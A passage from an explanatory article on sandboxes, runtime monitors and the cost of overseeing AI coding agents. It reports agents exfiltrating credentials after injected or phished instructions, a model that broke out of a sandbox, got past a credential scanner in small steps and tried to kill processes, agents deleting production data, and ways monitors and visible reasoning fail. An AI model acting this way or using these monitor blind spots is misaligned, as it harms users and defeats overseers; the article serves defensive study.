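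Teams also need to check which parts of the agent are inside the boundary. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the file-editing tools, outside tool services and hooks run directly on the host. The built-in sandbox would therefore not have contained the project hooks that ran before the trust question. To enclose these parts too, a team can run the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. The sandbox runtime starts with default limits if its usual settings file is missing, so starting without an error doesn't prove that the team's own rules are in force.

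A sandbox also restricts code only while the code runs inside it. The repaired export script will go back to running every night, where those limits may not apply. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session with write access to certain configuration files could add hooks that run outside the sandbox the next time someone starts Claude Code. Its runtime blocks changes to the best-known of these files, but on Linux it lists the files to protect when the session starts, and Anthropic advises reviewing anything created later. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) reports a similar limitation in its own system, which protects only the kinds of file that its rules name.

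*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a sandbox that returns an agent's work as a list of proposed edits. A program outside the virtual machine approves or refuses the edits file by file before writing any of them. Edits to files that control automated builds or hold credentials need the user's explicit consent. These checks amount to a second code inspection as the work leaves the sandbox.

### A leak that the user requested

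In February 2026, Anthropic staged a phishing exercise on its own staff. A researcher persuaded an employee to run a prepared prompt in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials 24 times. Because every run used the same prompt, this result doesn't measure how often phishing succeeds in general.

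Code inspection had no suspicious file to examine, because the instructions were in the prompt and came from the user, whom the model is meant to follow. A check that compares the model's actions with the user's request would have found that the user had asked for them. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network could have worked, because they apply no matter who gives the instructions. A file limit would have kept the credentials out of reach, and a network limit would have blocked the connection.

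Auto mode's later hard denial for sending secrets outside should also cover this case, if the classifier recognises it. The sandbox doesn't depend on the classifier. Claude Code's sandbox limits network access by default but allows reads, so a team that wants to protect credentials at the file level has to block access to the folders that hold them.

### What an approved address permits

Network limits can fail to stop data theft through a service the agent is allowed to contact. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that planted instructions in a file in a Claude Cowork user's folder could lead the agent to upload other files from that folder to a stranger's Anthropic account. The upload went to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork must be able to contact because the model runs there.

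The virtual machine worked as intended throughout. The program that filters Cowork's network traffic let the request through because the destination was on its list of approved addresses. It had no rule about whose account would receive the files. Anthropic had treated the list as a set of safe destinations, but approving an address allows access to every function of the service behind it.

To fix this, Anthropic added a filter inside the virtual machine that passes requests to its service only if they carry the credential issued to that session. A check on the server would not have worked because the upload looked like any other customer's request by the time it arrived there. Anthropic also noted that the standard components of its sandboxes had held up, but the network filter it had built itself had failed.

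Lists of approved domains can be long. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under security restrictions, uses a list of 205 domains adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web. A team that adopts such a list should consider what an agent could do at each domain, including whether it could publish or store anything there.

A narrower permission can limit what the agent does at an address as well as which addresses it can reach. Claude Code on the web routes all traffic to code repositories through a program outside the sandbox. This program checks, for example, that the agent is sending code only to the branch set up for the task before adding the real credential. In the export case, approving the internal server could also let the agent overwrite another department's reports. A login that can write only to the export folder would prevent this.

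Even a narrow permission doesn't control what a message contains. According to *Names Are Not Objects*, scanning outgoing text for secrets catches only careless or word-for-word leaks. The paper proposes either tracking sensitive data through the whole run or making sure that no part of the task has both sensitive data and a way to send it out.

Wang and Zheng's tool supports the second remedy by splitting a job into stages with different limits. The first stage of the nightly export could query the database and write the report, with no other connections. The next could upload the report but not access the database. An error in the upload stage could expose that night's report, but not the rest of the customer records. Someone would still have to check what the first stage puts in the report.

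### Isolation against visibility

Companies often install security software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious processes and files. When their security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't observe what the agent was doing. The agent was isolated in a virtual machine, which the software could detect only as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which can help to explain a leak but not to stop it, and acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

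gVisor once had a similar problem. A program running inside it doesn't appear in the host's list of processes, and Falco, an open-source monitor that raises alerts about suspicious system calls, couldn't be installed in its sandboxes. Guerra, Susini and Jiménez Miras, in *Getting started with gVisor support in Falco*, describe the solution from 2022. gVisor already handles the container's system calls, so it can send a message about them to Falco, which runs outside. The first version covered only some of the events that Falco can use. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* now lists reporting points for all system calls. Administrators have to switch the stream on, and they still need a monitor to interpret it.

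Ghosh argues against putting a monitor inside a virtual machine, because code with full control of the machine could stop the monitor or feed it false information. Tracekit Box instead keeps its record outside, at the virtual machine's few exits. The virtual machine has no network card, so every connection has to go through a program on the host, which decides whether to allow it and signs a record of the decision. In a demonstration run, the record covered seven commands and 39 connections.

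The record omits anything that never reaches an exit. If an operator starts a script that runs a hundred further commands, the record shows the script and any connections it made, but not those commands. For most encrypted connections, it shows the destination but not the content. Ghosh hasn't yet tested the system against a capable agent that is trying to get out.

Airlock's log is more detailed because it includes each file request, with 236,000 in the busiest run. Abdollahi and colleagues caution that it still doesn't fully trace the agent's computations or establish the intent behind a permitted action. In the Cowork leak, for instance, a log at the boundary would have shown an ordinary request to an approved service.

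In the export repair, such a log would show all three upload attempts but not the engineer's request, which is also unavailable to a kernel check. The harness keeps the request in its own record, which is outside the sandbox in designs like Cowork's and can be read while the agent works.

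## Watching the run as it unfolds

The harness's record and the log at the sandbox boundary grow while the export agent works, so a monitor can read them during the run. It reads the events in order and decides after each one whether to raise an alarm, pause the session or block the next step. For many rules, it needs to remember only a few facts from earlier events rather than reread the whole record each time.

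### A rule with one bit of memory

Suppose the company treats the finished customer report as a secret file and adds a rule that once anything in the run has read a secret file, nothing may connect to an address outside an approved list, which contains the database and the internal file server. The rule is Schneider's two-state monitor with a list of exceptions.

The monitor stores a single bit, *s*, which starts at 0. The monitor blocks an event if *s* = 1 and the event is a connection to an unlisted address. Otherwise it lets the event through, and sets *s* to 1 if the event reads a secret file. In the table, the agent also looks up the database's public documentation before it edits the script.

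| Event | *s* before | Verdict | *s* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the script and its log | 0 | Allow | 0 |
| It opens the documentation site, which is unlisted | 0 | Allow | 0 |
| It edits the script | 0 | Allow | 0 |
| The script queries the database and writes the report | 0 | Allow | 0 |
| The script reads the report in order to upload it | 0 | Allow | 1 |
| The script connects to the internal server, twice | 1 | Allow | 1 |
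| The upload command connects to a public file-sharing site | 1 | Block | 1 |

Each step of the violation is allowed on its own, and the two break the rule only when they happen in this order. The script has to read the report to deliver it, and the documentation site is unlisted, just like the file-sharing site.

The rule also causes false alarms. If the agent went back to the documentation after the first upload attempt, the monitor would block the connection, because one bit can't show whether a connection carries anything from the report. The monitor can't safely reset the bit to 0 on its own, since a copy of the report may remain in another file or in the text the model has received. A person could reset it after checking, or the team could start a new session without the report.

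The monitor also needs events small enough to separate reading a file from opening a connection. The command at step 5 reads the report and opens a connection. If no earlier step had read the report, a monitor that received only whole commands would find *s* = 0 and let the upload through. System calls are small enough because the read and the connection are separate calls.

### Labels that follow the data

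A monitor that stores a label for every file can be more precise. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) presents one for agents that use a shell. It stores a label for each file and network address, a label for the agent's context (the text the model has received so far), and the agent's current level of privilege on the machine. The confidentiality labels, from lowest to highest, are public, internal, sensitive and secret.

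Each kind of event updates these labels in a fixed way. Here *T* is the context's label, *σ*(*f*) is the label of file *f*, and *a* ⊔ *b* is the higher of labels *a* and *b*. If a command prints *f*, the model receives the file's contents, so *T* becomes *T* ⊔ *σ*(*f*). If the agent then writes to a file *g*, the text may derive from anything in its context, so *σ*(*g*) becomes *σ*(*g*) ⊔ *T*. Copying one file to another passes on the source's label without changing *T*, because the model never receives the contents. A blocked action changes no labels.

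Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that may send status reports to an outside site but must not send the company's inventory there. Tether allows the agent to upload a public report. It also allows the agent to copy the inventory over the report, but the report's label then changes to sensitive. When the agent runs the same upload command again, Tether blocks it. Tether would also block the upload if the agent had first copied the inventory through temporary files, because each copy gets the same label. The agent can still upload other public files, which the one-bit rule would have prevented.

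To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a temporary layer over the file system, traces its system calls and holds its outgoing requests at a local relay. If the rules permit everything the command did, Tether makes the file changes permanent; otherwise it discards them. Holding actions back, as an edit automaton does, works well for files. A network request usually can't wait until the command has finished, so Tether forwards or drops it based on the events up to that point. If the command breaks a rule later, Tether can't recall the requests it has already forwarded.

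System calls don't show exactly how data moves inside a program, so Tether over-approximates. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first.

The researchers wrote the policy's 24 rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved seven guarantees that hold for runs of any length. One is that secret data never leaves the local machine and its local addresses. Another is that the agent can't gain extra privileges after it has received sensitive or untrusted data. The proofs cover the rules and the label updates but not the translation from system calls into events, so the researchers tested that part with randomly generated file operations and with an agent told to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts at first and in none after three versions.

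### Tether's results and their scope

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, one on system administration and one on software engineering. They also ran an open-source implementation of Claude Code's auto mode with Sonnet 5 on the same recordings, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

| Monitor | Administration: harmful runs caught, of 199 | Administration: harmless runs blocked, of 218 | Engineering: harmful runs caught, of 145 | Engineering: harmless runs blocked, of 1,372 |
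|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 | 5 (2.3%) | 145 | 69 (5.0%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 173 | 77 (35.3%) | 142 | 78 (5.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 164 | 32 (14.7%) | 143 | 23 (1.7%) |

These are rates per run, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action. Tether was clearly better on the administration tasks. On the engineering tasks, auto mode with the added policy missed only two harmful runs and blocked a third as many harmless ones as Tether did.

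Tether's perfect recall applies only to runs it can model. The test left out runs in which the agent started background processes or queried databases, and runs the researchers couldn't replay. It also left out attacks that consist only of what the agent writes, such as a malicious change to a file it is allowed to edit. No rule about data flows would catch such attacks. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2% of the runs in the administration benchmark and 22.1% of those in the engineering benchmark need a monitor that can interpret content.

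Tether can stop background processes and database connections by banning them, but the export repair script has to query the database, so a ban on connections would not work there. If Tether allowed connections, it could not distinguish a query for customer orders from a harmless one.

The policy had also been partly fitted to the benchmark. A language model drafted it, and the researchers tried it on benchmark runs and revised it until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones. A team with its own systems should expect similar rounds of revision, and may see more errors than these until it has completed them.

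Most of the 74 false alarms are understandable. In 50, the agent edited a protected file that the task hadn't mentioned, and in seven it contacted an undeclared address. A team might want the monitor to ask a person in such cases. The other 17 arose when the agent read files marked sensitive or secret, for example by searching every file on the machine for a word. Tether then treated the agent as having received the secrets and blocked its later actions.

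Because harmful runs are rare, most blocked runs in ordinary use would still be harmless. At an illustrative rate of one harmful run in a thousand, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean that about 50 in every 51 blocked runs were harmless.

### What the agent's own record leaves out

A trajectory records an agent's actions one at a time, so it may contain a single line for a script that does fifty things. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the agent in a microVM and records, from outside the agent, the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts.

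In one of their examples, they added a malicious script to a skill for checking citations. The agent's trajectory shows one command that finished successfully, so someone who read only the trajectory would have no reason to be suspicious. The system calls show that the script opened the user's private key and connected to an unknown server before running the citation check the user expected.

Each of AgentSpy's security rules tests a single system call. The rules cover reading credentials, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running programs from untrusted places or gaining privileges, and contacting unlisted addresses. In the example, the read and the connection each set off an alert, so AgentSpy does not need memory to link them. But the rule against contacting unlisted addresses also treats every visit to an unlisted documentation site as a violation, even if the agent has never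 accessed a secret.

To test the rules, Bühler and colleagues took one case from each of five categories of attack and ran each case five times with the malicious instruction and five times without. The agent, which used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. AgentSpy detected 14 of these attacks and raised no alerts in the other 32 runs. All four misses came from the same case, in which a script added an outside destination to the project's version-control settings. The change stayed inside the workspace and would have caused harm only if the agent had later sent code to that destination. With so few cases, the 78% detection rate depends mostly on which attacks the researchers chose.

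AgentSpy applies its rules to the recorded calls and lets an attack run to completion in the microVM, so it is better suited to testing a skill than to protecting a live system. The researchers found no significant slowdown, but with ten runs per condition they could have detected only a large one.

They also found unexpected behaviour in ordinary tasks that a check of the finished work would have missed. Among 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed every test, 16 included activity unrelated to the task, most commonly contacting a service that the task didn't call for. In six combinations, the agent had read the files used to grade it.

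Agents also make unrequested connections outside benchmarks. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent already had the correct data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public text-sharing site, without permission, to get a web address it could cite. A monitor that also receives the conversation could check whether anyone had agreed to such an upload.

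### Models that read the whole run

A language model can serve as that monitor. It receives the user's request, the agent's actions and their results, and often the agent's visible reasoning, and judges whether the run as a whole still matches what the user wanted. It uses this record, perhaps condensed, as its memory, so nobody has to decide in advance which facts to store.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic this way. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model, and it received everything the agent had received and done, including the agent's reasoning. Cases it rated more serious went to a person within 30 minutes. Most of the remaining 0.1% came from unusual or local set-ups that the monitoring didn't cover yet. This gap can matter more than its size suggests if unusual set-ups also have unusual permissions.

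The monitor found agents that disguised commands, used other copies of the model to get around restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI described its models as too eager to work around restrictions when pursuing a user's goal, but it had found no sabotage or scheming. In one of the odder cases, an automated loop repeatedly asked an agent for the time. After hundreds of requests, the agent started to reply with instructions meant to manipulate whoever was reading. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation. A monitor that received only one request and one reply would have had little chance of working out what was happening.

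OpenAI could not say how many cases the monitor missed. The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently, along with other cases, but employees report only what they notice. If, hypothetically, they had reported 50 runs and the monitor had flagged them all, its true miss rate on runs of that kind could still be as high as about 6%. The lack of detected sabotage is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have flagged it. OpenAI said at the time that testing the monitor against deliberately difficult cases was a high priority.

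Critics also objected that a model might not report misbehaviour by a copy of itself. OpenAI agreed that this risk needed watching, and said that several monitors, including older models, read each run. Additional monitors help only if they catch misbehaviour that the others miss.

### A long run whose steps looked acceptable

A few months later, OpenAI had to pause one of its models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the internal model, which was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that the tests before deployment had not revealed.

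In one case, the user told the model to post its results only to an internal chat channel. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them to a public code repository. The sandbox was supposed to prevent outside access, and earlier models had given up at this point, but this one kept trying for about an hour and found a weakness. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

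The second case shows why checks on single actions weren't enough. The model was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A scanner that looked for access credentials blocked its first attempt. The model then tried again through a series of steps, which the scanner missed because it looked for a complete credential in one place. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. The model had also stated plainly what it was doing, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, but the scanner wasn't designed to read those parts of the trajectory.

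OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring access, it turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's limit or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and either stops the work or lets it continue. Pausing is a sensible response for a monitor that is sometimes wrong, because a false alarm only delays the run.

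To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. It gave no counts, and the model didn't necessarily attempt the same thing in each replay, so the result can't be converted into a miss rate. The replays also came from the incidents that had prompted the new safeguards, which makes them a poor guide to kinds of misbehaviour nobody has encountered yet.

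The "low severity" label is also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, and nothing happened only because the command timed out. The label fits the damage in that case but understates what the model tried to do. In another missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees.

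After limited access resumed, OpenAI observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks before the July report. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the pause and the candour but objected that OpenAI hadn't explained why its earlier monitoring caught the behaviour only afterwards. He also argued that the monitor catches attempts without removing the model's inclination to make them, so the company will depend on it more as models become more capable. The training on remembering instructions answers only part of this objection, because a model that openly describes how it is getting past a scanner has not simply forgotten that the scanner is there.

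### When the verdict comes too late

The public submission shows the main weakness of monitoring that doesn't make the agent wait. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but strangers had already read it. A review within 30 minutes would also come too late to stop the export agent's upload, which takes seconds. The company could still use the review to identify which customers to notify and to stop the agent from uploading the next night's report.

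A monitor that can pause a session does better, but only if the early steps of a violation are recognisable. In the export repair, a monitor could treat the two refused uploads as a warning, pause the run after the second, and ask the engineer what to do before the agent has proposed anything wrong. But many agents retry a failed upload for good reasons, so this rule would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. A rule triggered only by the connection to the file-sharing site would interrupt much less, but it would have to block the connection itself. How often the monitor should check the run, and when the agent should wait for it, also depend on cost.

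### Long records

Reading the whole run can also make it harder to judge. After an agent has worked for hours, the sentence where the user set a limit may be a tiny part of the record. OpenAI found that its agents got worse at remembering instructions as runs grew longer, and a monitor built on a similar model has to find the same instruction in the same long record. Anthropic's auto mode classifier also did worse when it received more of the run, though the extra material included the agent's own arguments.

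Neither result measures how quickly a monitor's accuracy falls with length. Still, a team can reduce the danger by having a program store facts that the monitor would otherwise have to search for. The harness can keep the user's limits, the list of approved addresses and the bit for "has read a secret file" in a short separate note, and show the monitor that note each time. For the export agent, the note might record that the engineer asked for a repair, that customer data is involved, and that the internal server has refused two uploads. The monitor would then have the important facts about step 5 without rereading the logs from step 1.

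### Visible reasoning is becoming less informative

Agents often write out their intentions, as the model that got past the credential scanner did, and this has made monitoring easier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

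*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain of five conditions that monitoring through visible reasoning depends on, and argues that every known failure violates at least one of them. For example, monitoring fails if the monitor is too weak to notice harm, even if the reasoning is candid. Two possible failures are particularly important for a team that relies on visible reasoning: the model may not need to write its reasoning down, or it may control what it writes.

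In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to shape their visible reasoning on request, which was encouraging for monitoring. By November the outlook was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examined how different parts of training affect this ability and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Models that predict text better after initial training can solve more problems without written reasoning, and some changes to their architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over what it writes, as can training on text from other models. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability,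 but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Developers are unlikely to give up the improvements in prediction that cause part of the problem.

AISI found the same trend when it tested models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes.

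Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though this was still difficult to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI measured only what models can do under explicit instructions, not how often they do it in ordinary use. An overeager agent like the one repairing the export has not been told to hide anything, so its reasoning may well remain useful for some time.

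Judging only an agent's actions doesn't solve the problem either. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of the total. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The figures show what a capable model can do when told to escape, which is a harder test for a monitor than an agent that is only trying to deliver a report.

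Monitors that read an agent's reasoning are most vulnerable when they have little other evidence. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. For the upload at step 5, the destination and the file are also clues. If the agent subtly changed the export script so that it dropped some customers' orders, the reasoning might be the only early sign, and reviewing the code would be safer than relying on the agent to mention the change.

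Visible reasoning can still give a team good reason to pause an agent, such as when the agent writes that it is about to get around a restriction. If the reasoning contains no such statement, the monitor should judge the action as strictly as it would have without seeing the reasoning. Some providers return the reasoning only in encrypted form, so teams that use them can monitor only actions and results.

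## Budgeting for delay and cost

A capable model could reread the whole run before every action, but the export agent would then spend much of the night waiting. Oversight has five separate costs, and a change that lowers one often raises another:

- *Waiting time*, for each action that a blocking check holds up.
- *Computation*, for each verdict. This is mostly the price of running a model.
- *Human attention*, for each flag that reaches a person.
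- *Lost work*, when a false alarm stops or misdirects a harmless run.
- *Harm before a late verdict*, when the agent carries on while the check is still running.

### What a two-stage check costs

In a two-stage check like auto mode's, only the actions that the fast stage flags go on to the reasoning stage. If the stages cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ per action and the fast stage flags a share *f*, the average cost per checked action is

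*c*₁ + *f*·*c*₂.

Anthropic's fast stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary tool calls, so 10,000 checked actions need 850 second-stage reviews. Because harmful actions are rare, *f* is almost the same as the fast stage's false-alarm rate, and making this stage stricter increases the amount of second-stage reasoning. The formula also gives the average wait, which can mislead. If the stages took half a second and six seconds, the average wait would be about one second, but most actions would wait half a second and the flagged ones six and a half.

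Reusing the processed prompt lowers *c*₂. A model has to process its whole prompt before it writes anything, but the provider can store the result and reuse it when a later prompt begins with the same text. Anthropic gives both stages the same prompt except for the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse almost all of the first stage's processing, and most of *c*₂ comes from generating its written reasoning.

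Anthropic gives no prices, so the prices here are illustrative. Suppose processing the prompt costs 10 units and writing the reasoning costs 20. Reasoning about every action would then cost 30 units per action. With two stages, the average is 10 + 0.085 × 30, or about 12.6. If reusing a stored prompt costs a tenth as much as processing it afresh, *c*₂ falls from 30 to 21 and the average to about 11.8. Most of the remaining cost is *c*₁, the cost of reading the record for each action. A team can reduce that too if each check starts with the same text as the last and adds the latest actions at the end.

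A monitor that costs less to run may also give worse verdicts. OpenAI runs Auto-review at a low reasoning setting, although Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and the user's intentions.

### The boundary sets the review bill

The number of actions that need a check matters as much as the price of each check. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative count of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex:

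| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved by Auto-review | 713 |
| Denied, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have required users to answer all 720 requests instead of three. OpenAI paid for about 103 reviews for each of the seven denials. The count doesn't show how many of those denials were correct.

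These proportions depend on the sandbox settings. If the export agent's sandbox blocked all network access, the agent would need one review to run the script, another to retry the upload and a third for the public site. It would need only one review if the sandbox allowed access to the database and the internal server, and none if the network were open. A low number of reviews can mean that the sandbox fits the task or that it is too loose.

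Delegation increases the cost of monitoring. When an agent in auto mode hands part of its task to another agent, Anthropic's classifier checks the handover and the second agent's actions, then checks that agent's full action history when it returns its results.

### Interruptions and lost work

The two-stage formula also applies when the second stage is a person. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. A small model approved about 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a chat channel for someone to review. At that rate, 10,000 actions would produce about 1,000 messages, which would take nearly 17 hours to review at one minute each.

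A person may also take far longer to answer an approval request than to decide on it. The same engineer once started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready in the morning. If a check had paused that run for approval at 11 p.m., most of the night's work would not have been done. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This figure measures convenience and doesn't show how many of the missing interruptions were needed.

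A false alarm does little harm when the agent can try something else, but repeated ones can end a run. Anthropic's auto mode stops and asks the user after it denies three actions in a row or 20 in total. If the agent is running unattended and cannot ask the user, the software ends the process.

Even a correct warning can derail an agent. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested a small model that predicted when an agent was about to fail its task. The system then either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent fails without help, *r* the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it disrupts. The success rate changes by

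*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*,

so intervention helps only if *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*).

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time. Intervention rescued about 12% of the failures but disrupted about 56% of the successes, so it would help only above a threshold failure rate of about 82%. It helped slightly in the pilot, and in the full test the best version raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. On a question-answering test where another agent normally succeeded 64% of the time, intervention based on the same predictor cut the success rate by about 26 points, even though the predictor would correctly rank a failing case against a successful one about 94% of the time. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 tasks before switching on such a monitor.

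Their monitor was meant to improve results, whereas a team trying to prevent a leak may accept some failed tasks. The team should still measure how many harmless runs fail because of its monitor, since counting only wrong verdicts would miss some of the damage.

The wording of a refusal also affects whether an agent complies. *ActPlane* (2026) tested a monitor in the operating system's kernel with refusals that explained the rule and with generic ones. In 114 runs that broke a rule, the monitor detected the violation and the agent then complied in 86 cases with explanations, but in only 27 with generic refusals. Explanations also made the monitor's mistakes more disruptive. Among 76 runs that obeyed the rules, the number it wrongly disrupted rose from one to 18, mostly because some rules were too broad.

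### Letting the agent carry on

OpenAI's developer documentation recommends using blocking checks when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high, and asynchronous checks when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work.

The length of the delay matters a lot when a check is asynchronous, because the agent keeps acting until the check finishes. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 more actions in 30 minutes, the limit OpenAI set for human review of its monitor's more serious flags. That figure may be an underestimate. According to *ActPlane*, a model typically takes two to ten seconds per turn, so an agent whose commands finish quickly could take several times as many actions.

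One action can also do a lot of damage. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady rate, a monitor that stopped the running command after ten seconds would have saved about 43,000 files, while one that could only block the next action might have saved none.

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the company's live database and all its backups. Intervening after ten seconds would have been too late to prevent the deletion, which caused a 30-hour outage.

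### When waiting is worth it

A simple calculation can show which actions should wait. Let *q* be the chance that an action is harmful, *m* the check's miss rate and *w* the time the agent waits. Waiting costs *w* every time. It helps only if the action is harmful and the check catches it, which happens with probability *q*(1 − *m*). If *L* is the loss that the same verdict would fail to prevent by arriving late, waiting is worth it when

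*q*(1 − *m*)*L* > *w*.

The loss has two parts:

*L* = (1 − *u*)*H* + (*D*/*t*)*r*.

*H* is the size of the harm, and *u* is the share of it that someone can still undo after the late verdict. *D* is the delay and *t* is the time between actions, so the agent takes *D*/*t* further actions during the delay. *r* is the cost of redoing one of those actions, assuming they all have to be redone.

The numbers below are illustrative except for the 17% miss rate, which comes from Anthropic's March test. All losses are in seconds of work, and an hour of the agent's time counts as much as an hour of a person's, which probably overstates the loss from waiting. The blocking check takes three seconds, the late verdict arrives after 30 minutes, and the agent acts every ten seconds.

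If the agent makes a bad edit to the export script, version control can restore the old version, so *u* is 1. The loss is the 180 later actions, or 1,800 seconds of work. Waiting is worth it if the chance of a bad edit exceeds 3 / (0.83 × 1,800), about one in 500. If the late verdict took one minute, the threshold would rise to about 6%. For reversible actions, a team can therefore often do better by speeding up the asynchronous check than by making the agent wait.

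Nobody can undo the upload to a public site, so *u* is 0. If notifying customers and dealing with the consequences took 500 hours, waiting would be worth it even if only one such upload in 500,000 were harmful. The decision would be the same if the true figure were 50 hours.

False alarms from a blocking check add to the delay. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a ten-second retry adds an average of 0.04 seconds per action. If the run instead waited 20 minutes for someone to answer each false alarm, the average added delay would be 4.8 seconds per action, longer than the check itself takes.

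The hardest value to estimate is often *u*. A backup makes an action reversible only if the agent can't destroy the backup too. Before April, someone at PocketOS might reasonably have treated a deleted database as recoverable because the company had backups. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the founder, Jer Crane, also blamed the company's cloud provider, whose interface wiped the backups after the main database was gone.

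The calculation also assumes that the early and late checks are equally accurate. If the slower check is more accurate, a team can run a quick blocking check before the action and a thorough review afterwards. The team can also make more actions reversible, as Tether does with its temporary file layer.

### How often to look at a run

A monitor that reads the whole run can be too expensive to use after every action. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that inspects coding agents at fixed intervals, every five steps in one test. It runs asynchronously, so the agent never has to wait. A model reads the record so far and looks for ignored instructions, unrequested changes, loops and repeated tool errors. If it finds any of these, the harness adds advice to the agent's conversation as soon as the verdict is ready.

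Meta tested the monitor Wink for 15 days by switching it on for half of its live traffic. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, and sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for). Engineers intervened 4.2% less often, so oversight took slightly less of their attention.

Nanda and colleagues also report that agents recovered in 90.9% of runs with one intervention and 79.1% of those with several. These figures are harder to interpret because some agents would have recovered anyway, and the advice sometimes arrived after the agent had corrected itself.

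Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cadence* that checking at a fixed interval wastes inspections on healthy runs and leaves failing ones unchecked for too long. Cadence first inspects a run at its fifth step, before the proposed action executes, and the agent waits for the verdict. If the run looks healthy or has only minor problems, the action goes ahead with some advice for later steps, and the next interval grows by two steps, up to 20. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, Cadence discards the action, makes the agent try again and resets the interval to five.

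The researchers tested it on 300 bug-fixing tasks. The table shows results for an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.2 as the monitor. Token counts include both models.

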